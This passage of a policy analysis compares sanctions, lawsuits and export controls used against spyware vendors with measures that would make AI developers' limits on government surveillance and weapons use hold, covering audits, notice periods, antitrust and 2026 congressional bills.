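That could be a good reason, because sanctions are supposed to change behaviour, and people have less incentive to leave a sanctioned business if leaving doesn't get them off the list. The government followed the same logic with Sandvine, but it announced what that company had changed. The Treasury published no evidence that the three had left Intellexa. In a U.S. Senate (2026) letter, Elizabeth Warren and four colleagues complained that the Treasury had acted without giving Congress the briefing that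 committee staff had requested three weeks earlier. That same month, Google had reported that Intellexa was evading restrictions and still selling.

NSO tried to improve its position through a change of ownership. In October 2025 it confirmed that an American investment group led by the film producer Robert Simonds had taken control. David Friedman, Trump's former ambassador to Israel, became executive chairman. NSO kept its headquarters in Israel and remained under Israeli export control. American ownership does not take a company off the Entity List, and WhatsApp was still calling NSO "blacklisted" in June 2026. But the new owners presumably expect connections in Washington to help. NSO has argued that the WhatsApp injunction would harm its future work for the US government, which suggests that it hopes for such work while still on the list.

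These reversals weaken the penalties that remain. A vendor that expects a listing to last ten years may decline a contract with an abusive ministry. The same contract looks much safer if the vendor expects the next administration to lift the listing, or expects to escape it through a sale to American investors.

### The Pall Mall Process

Britain and France started the Pall Mall Process in February 2024, partly so that responses to spyware would not depend on the United States. It brings together governments, companies and civil society groups to agree on how states should develop, buy and use commercial hacking tools. In April 2025 it produced a code of practice for states, which more than 20 governments have since endorsed. The code calls for clear legal limits on the use of these tools, independent oversight, export controls and support for victims.

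The code is voluntary, so a state that endorses it and then hacks a journalist faces no penalty. Its supporters include Italy and Greece, which have both had spyware scandals. Their participation has some value because critics can now measure them against a standard they have accepted. But Israel, which licenses the exports of NSO and several other leading vendors, has not endorsed the code.

The process has so far produced documents and meetings, but no government is publicly known to have cancelled a spyware contract because of the code. A good test will be whether the supporting governments start refusing to buy from vendors with bad records. Together, they could deprive a vendor of many of its best-paying customers without needing a treaty.

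### Which of these tools could reach AI?

| Tool | Whom it could reach in AI | If a US agency is the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuit by a platform | A customer who uses a model to attack the platform, and perhaps a developer who takes part | The federal hacking statute exempts lawfully authorised police and intelligence work |
| Entity List | Foreign developers, and foreign agencies that need US technology | The government has no reason to use it |
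| Financial sanctions | Foreign customers, whom American developers may then not serve | The government has no reason to use them |
| Visa bans | Foreign executives and officials | No effect on US citizens |
| Limits on federal purchases | Any developer that wants federal business | They work only if the agency obeys them and the president keeps them |
| Voluntary codes | States that choose to follow them | They work only if the United States follows them |

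The Entity List could hurt a foreign AI developer much as it hurt Sandvine, if the developer depends on American chips or software. In 2019 the United States had already listed two Chinese makers of face recognition systems, SenseTime and Megvii, over the repression of Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. It listed the region's police authorities at the same time, so the list can also cover government customers. The list's effect on hosted AI models is less certain, because US export rules have generally not treated the use of software over the internet as an export.

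Financial sanctions would fill much of that gap. An American developer may not sell a service to a sanctioned foreign agency, even if its own acceptable-use policy allows the sale. Sanctions help a developer that wants to refuse, because it can tell the customer that the sale is illegal, and its competitors in the United States face the same ban.

Lawsuits like WhatsApp's against NSO would succeed more easily against AI customers than against developers. If a security agency's contractor used a model to write code and break into a messaging service, the service could sue the contractor. To hold the developer liable under the hacking statutes, the service would probably have to show that the developer took part in the break-in, and selling general access to a model falls far short of that. NSO lost because it had run much of the attack itself. A developer whose engineers worked with the customer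 to tune a model for such an operation would be at greater risk of liability.

An order like Biden's could influence American developers most directly. If federal agencies could not buy a model from any company that had knowingly let a foreign government use it to track dissidents, developers would have the same commercial reason to check their foreign customers that spyware vendors had in 2023. The Paragon contract suggests that someone outside the purchasing agency would need to apply such a rule, and that an agency would need to publish its reasons for clearing a supplier.

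All of this assumes that the government imposing the penalty objects to what the customer is doing. A US agency is unlikely to sanction a company that serves it, and the Pentagon used its supply chain powers against Anthropic for refusing. Other governments could still act. Europeans, for example, could stop buying from an American developer that helped US agencies monitor people in Europe. But the developer's own government would push it in the opposite direction, and can usually do it more harm.

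## What an AI developer's policy would need in order to hold

Whether a restriction on US government agencies holds therefore depends largely on what the developer arranged before the dispute began. Eight features would make such a restriction harder to remove or ignore. Outsiders could check several of them in published documents, and each has a drawback for the developer.

### Eight features and their costs

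A prohibition should describe the conduct it forbids rather than rely on the law to define that conduct. U.S. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's June 2026 bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, does this. It would forbid the Defense Department from using AI to "query, correlate, analyze" information about Americans inside the country for listed purposes, such as tracking them, mapping their associations, scoring them as threats or keeping dossiers on them. In OpenAI's contract, this wording would have ruled out the argument that searching existing records isn't surveillance. Such a list also covers legitimate work, so the bill makes exceptions, including one for identifying a specific and credible threat to a military base.

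References to law also go out of date. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons. OpenAI's contract cites the 2023 version of that directive. If the Pentagon now requires less human control, OpenAI will have to argue that the old version still applies. A ban that described the forbidden conduct itself would avoid that argument.

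For each exception, the developer should publish the use it permits, the type of customer and the end date. Outsiders would then not have needed a lawsuit to learn that Claude Gov's policy allowed offensive cyber operations. Some intelligence agencies would refuse to buy on those terms, even if the developer didn't name them. But the Pentagon already works under a similar rule. Last year's defence authorisation law makes the department notify Congress within 30 days when it waives its autonomous weapons directive (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, *The NDAA*, 2026). The notice must be unclassified and give the reason, the system and the expected duration, though the department can put secret details in a classified annex.

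The developer should also give a month's public notice before it loosens a rule. With that notice, OpenAI's staff and users could have organised objections to the 2024 deletion of its military ban before it took effect. The developer may lose customers who don't want to wait. It should be free to tighten a rule immediately, because it may need to forbid a new kind of abuse the same day.

If a contractor resells the model, the developer should require the contractor to include the same restriction in its contract with the agency, and should have the right to enforce it against the agency directly. Such a term would have settled which rule military customers had to follow when Microsoft resold OpenAI's tools while OpenAI banned military use. But the contractor would have to defend another company's rule in its own negotiations, and might prefer a supplier that has no such rule.

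Visibility matters most, because the other features do little if nobody learns of a breach. Where the developer can't see requests, it can ask for an independent auditor with security clearance who reads the logs and reports only whether a breach occurred. In Italy, an auditor could have searched the logs of Paragon's spyware without showing them to the company. The agency would have to trust another outsider with its secrets. Neither the agency nor the developer should be able to dismiss the auditor over an unwelcome finding.

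The developer also needs responses short of ending the contract, such as withdrawing one feature or suspending one unit's access. With these options, Cellebrite could have suspended the accused Serbian units' access while it reviewed the evidence, which might have prevented a later break-in. But a falsely accused unit would lose a useful tool for weeks.

An employee who notices a breach must be able to report it to someone other than the manager responsible for the account, without risking dismissal. Microsoft's employees protested for months before a newspaper investigation prompted the company to act, and a protected channel to the board might have led to an earlier inquiry. The company would have to investigate mistaken and malicious reports too. Staff on classified work can't take their evidence to an ordinary ombudsman, so the cleared auditor should also receive their reports.

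The last feature is revenue that doesn't depend on one customer, or on one group with the same interests. Axon sells mainly to police forces, which made it harder to keep face recognition off its body cameras. A developer could cap any customer's share of its revenue at a tenth, but it would have to turn down or postpone some large contracts. The cap would also give limited protection against a government that can frighten away the other customers, as Anthropic found.

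### What five developers have published

The table covers only the first six features because usage policies don't normally address staff reporting or revenue. "Undisclosed" means the developer has not published the information, while a dash means only that the answer isn't established.

| | Limits on government use | Exceptions and notice of changes | Terms for agencies that buy through contractors | Visibility and suspension |
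|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Public policy lists forbidden conduct; Claude Gov kept two bans | Publishes its power to make exceptions, but who has one is undisclosed; about a month's notice in 2025 and 2026 | Bind the agency to the usage policy | Both on its public service, neither on Claude Gov |
| OpenAI | Published Pentagon terms rely mostly on existing law | Full Pentagon contract undisclosed; no notice of the 2024 deletion | – | Runs its own classifiers, by its account; staff access to requests and any partial suspension undisclosed |
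| Google | "Any lawful purpose" on classified networks | Nimbus terms undisclosed; barely mentioned its 2025 deletions | – | Reportedly can't suspend Israeli agencies under Nimbus |
| Meta | No listed limits for exempt defence agencies | Names the exempt countries; announced the change without mentioning the old ban | Exempts defence contractors too | Neither, once a customer runs the model itself |
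| xAI | – | – | – | – |

A policy that combined Anthropic's wording with the technical control OpenAI claims would be stronger than either company's. But the Pentagon rejected wording like Anthropic's in February, and the June memorandum makes such technical control harder to keep.

xAI's row is empty because the only statement about its terms comes from a competitor. According to Tillipman, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that he assumed xAI would tell the Pentagon, "We'll do whatever you want." Altman was guessing, and had a reason to make OpenAI's terms look strict.

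### One ban in two deployments

Suppose a developer forbids customers from using its model to work out the movements or associations of identifiable people in the United States, even from records the customer already holds. It makes an exception for specific, credible threats. An analyst at a government agency uploads purchased location records for 40,000 phones and asks which ones were near a demonstration, then where each of those phones was at night.

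On the developer's public cloud service, the model might answer the first question, which could be an attempt to estimate the crowd's size. The second is more suspicious because it would reveal where the protesters live. A classifier flags it, and a reviewer finds that the same account has asked about two earlier demonstrations. The developer blocks file uploads for that account and asks the agency for an explanation. If the explanation is poor, the developer closes the account. All eight features are available here, but the agency keeps any answers it already has.

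If the agency runs the model on a classified network, as the Pentagon does with Claude Gov, the developer still has its policy's wording, its published exceptions, its notice period, its terms for contractors and its other customers. The model may still refuse. But the developer never receives the classifier's alert or learns about the earlier requests, so it has no reason to start an inquiry. It might hear from an employee with clearance who works with the agency, if there is one. A cleared auditor could restore visibility if the agency agreed to one.

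A developer's power to suspend service would be harder to restore. The June memorandum orders national security agencies to ensure that no company can block the use of an AI system they depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it "without Federal Government knowledge and approval". It is unclear whether that condition applies to the whole list or only to modifications. If it applies to the whole list, an agency could approve in advance a contract that lets the developer withdraw a feature once an auditor confirms a breach. Otherwise, the developer can't have that power.

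The same sentence casts doubt on OpenAI's safeguards, since a classifier that OpenAI controls can prevent a use. As Tillipman points out, Hegseth's January memo had already told the Pentagon to use models "free from usage policy constraints" that might limit lawful military work. The June memorandum adds a penalty by requiring agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies, including subcontractors, that repeatedly act against its policies. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) predicts that agencies will turn the memorandum's principles into contract requirements.

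The memorandum restricts a supplier's power to stop or change a system, but it does not prohibit the supplier or an auditor from learning how an agency uses the system. A developer negotiating classified work should therefore put most of its effort into getting an auditor.

### Common terms and antitrust law

If every leading developer insisted on the same surveillance ban, a customer could not avoid it by switching suppliers. But competitors who agree on the terms they will offer a customer risk breaking antitrust law, and good motives are a weak defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that their ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. In 1990 it ruled against lawyers in Washington who had jointly refused to take new court-appointed cases until the city paid them more.

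AI developers would have a better case than those lawyers if they asked for a safety rule and no extra money. But few companies would want to test that argument against a Justice Department that answers to the same president as the Pentagon. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* complains that US developers aren't working together even to stop foreign competitors from copying their models, a much less controversial aim.

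Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, proposed an exemption in July 2026. Their bill, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), would let developers agree to limit the use or release of AI if they first notified the Justice Department. The agreement would have to serve almost exclusively to reduce listed risks, including theft by hostile states, biological and cyber weapons, damage to critical infrastructure and loss of control over AI.

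The list does not include domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons as such, so developers that jointly refused the Pentagon's all-lawful-uses clause would get no protection. Developers also couldn't add a surveillance ban to an agreement about cyber weapons, because the agreement would then have a second purpose. The bill would also keep the companies' notices secret, so the public might not learn which uses they had agreed to restrict. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year.

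Even without an exemption, developers can publish their terms, independently decide to copy a competitor's, and lobby Congress together. Governments can also set common terms as buyers. The Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* (2026) proposes that states exclude military AI that fails verifiable legal requirements and give extra credit in tenders for qualities such as auditability. If several large buyers did this, suppliers would have a commercial reason to build the same features into everything they sell. This could work in Europe, but only if governments want limits on their own use of AI.

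### What Congress has proposed

Gillibrand's bill is the most detailed of the 2026 proposals on surveillance. It would also ban autonomous weapons but exempt some systems, such as supervised defences that protect a ship from a mass attack. A system for stopping a swarm of attack boats would probably be exempt. Congress can therefore write a ban with the exceptions that commanders need, which is difficult for a supplier that knows little about their operations.

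However, the bill covers only the Defense Department, so it would not restrict immigration agents. Allison-Hope and Levine write that federal agents used AI and other digital tools to track migrants and protesters during an immigration crackdown in Minnesota.

Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would make a named commander accountable for the use of force by AI-guided weapons. It would also bar an unmanned weapon that lost contact with its operator from choosing new targets.

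The Senate Armed Services Committee chose a milder text for the annual defence authorisation bill. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the text requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", a way for operators to intervene, and records of how systems select targets. It flatly prohibits using AI to decide to launch a nuclear weapon, but its protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than those in other Democratic senators' proposals.

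"Human judgment" is also a weaker requirement than it seems. Basumallik and colleagues explain that, under the Pentagon's existing directive, a commander can assess the situation, deploy a weapon and let it operate autonomously. If Congress adopts the phrase with that meaning, the law could permit weapons that Anthropic refused to support. The House version would leave the Pentagon even more discretion, giving it a year to update its own policy.

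A Senate vote to begin work on the bill failed 50 to 46 in July, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). In October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared a version passed by the full House with one approved only by committee in the Senate. Even if the Senate text becomes law, developers will probably still need their own terms on surveillance.

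Some proposals would give the Pentagon more information about its suppliers. Gillibrand's bill would make developers report incidents such as stolen models within 72 hours and newly discovered dangerous behaviour within a week. A bipartisan Senate bill would create new reporting requirements for large AI contractors, according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026). Developers also need information from the Pentagon, but Gillibrand's list of reportable incidents doesn't include a department's breach of a supplier's terms. Congress could add such breaches and have the reports sent to its own committees.

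### Protection for suppliers that refuse

Representative Sam Liccardo made the most direct response to Anthropic's treatment, proposing to amend the Defense Production Act to stop federal agencies from blacklisting companies that refuse to deploy high-risk technology. Axios' *Dems tee up legislative response to Pentagon AI fight* (2026) reported his plans in March. The amendment failed in committee, according to *House amendment responding to Pentagon-Anthropic conflict fails committee vote*. One critic objected that Congress had not yet worked out its own position on AI.

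This is a reason to delay detailed rules on AI, but a much weaker reason to let agencies punish a supplier in the meantime. Congress could adopt a narrower protection under which any agency could reject a supplier's terms and buy elsewhere, but could not exclude the supplier from other business merely for offering those terms openly. It could also amend the 2018 supply chain law to require evidence of hostile or deceptive conduct, which would reverse the D.C. Circuit's broad reading of "manipulate". The government would then act somewhat more slowly against a supplier whose intentions it suspected but couldn't prove.

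The government also has an interest in such a protection. Four trade associations warned in TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026) that technology companies would reconsider whether government work was worth the risk if an agency could turn a contract dispute into a supply chain designation. Trade associations have an obvious reason to predict this, and OpenAI and Google still signed with the Pentagon. The warning is more believable for a company that earns little from the government and could lose much more elsewhere.

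### Would a more permissive developer take the contract?

Critics of these measures can argue that a strict developer loses the contract to a permissive one. The Pentagon's experience supports them, since it got broader terms from OpenAI and Google within about two months of Anthropic's refusal. Israel's Unit 8200 reportedly began moving its data within days of the newspaper investigation, weeks before Microsoft suspended any services, and planned to transfer it to Amazon. The June memorandum should make switching easier, because it cites "dangerous dependencies on single vendors" and directs agencies to bring in models from several.

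But the same memorandum lets agencies keep a non-compliant supplier for up to a year where national security requires it. This exception suggests that agencies can't replace every model immediately. The General Services Administration, which suspended Anthropic's models in February, announced a new discount agreement with the company in October. And competitors don't always accept a customer's first terms. For example, OpenAI strengthened its surveillance clause under public pressure.

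How easily a customer can replace a developer depends on the task. In Anthropic's tests, an open-weight competitor was nearly as good as Claude at inferring where people lived from their posts, but much worse at writing guidance software for a drone. A developer with the best model can therefore delay some weapons work by refusing it, at least until competitors catch up. Refusing surveillance work will usually achieve less, because many models can already search location records or sort messages. A law that binds every supplier's customers would therefore help most with surveillance, but the Senate's defence bill is less specific on that subject than the proposals it left out.
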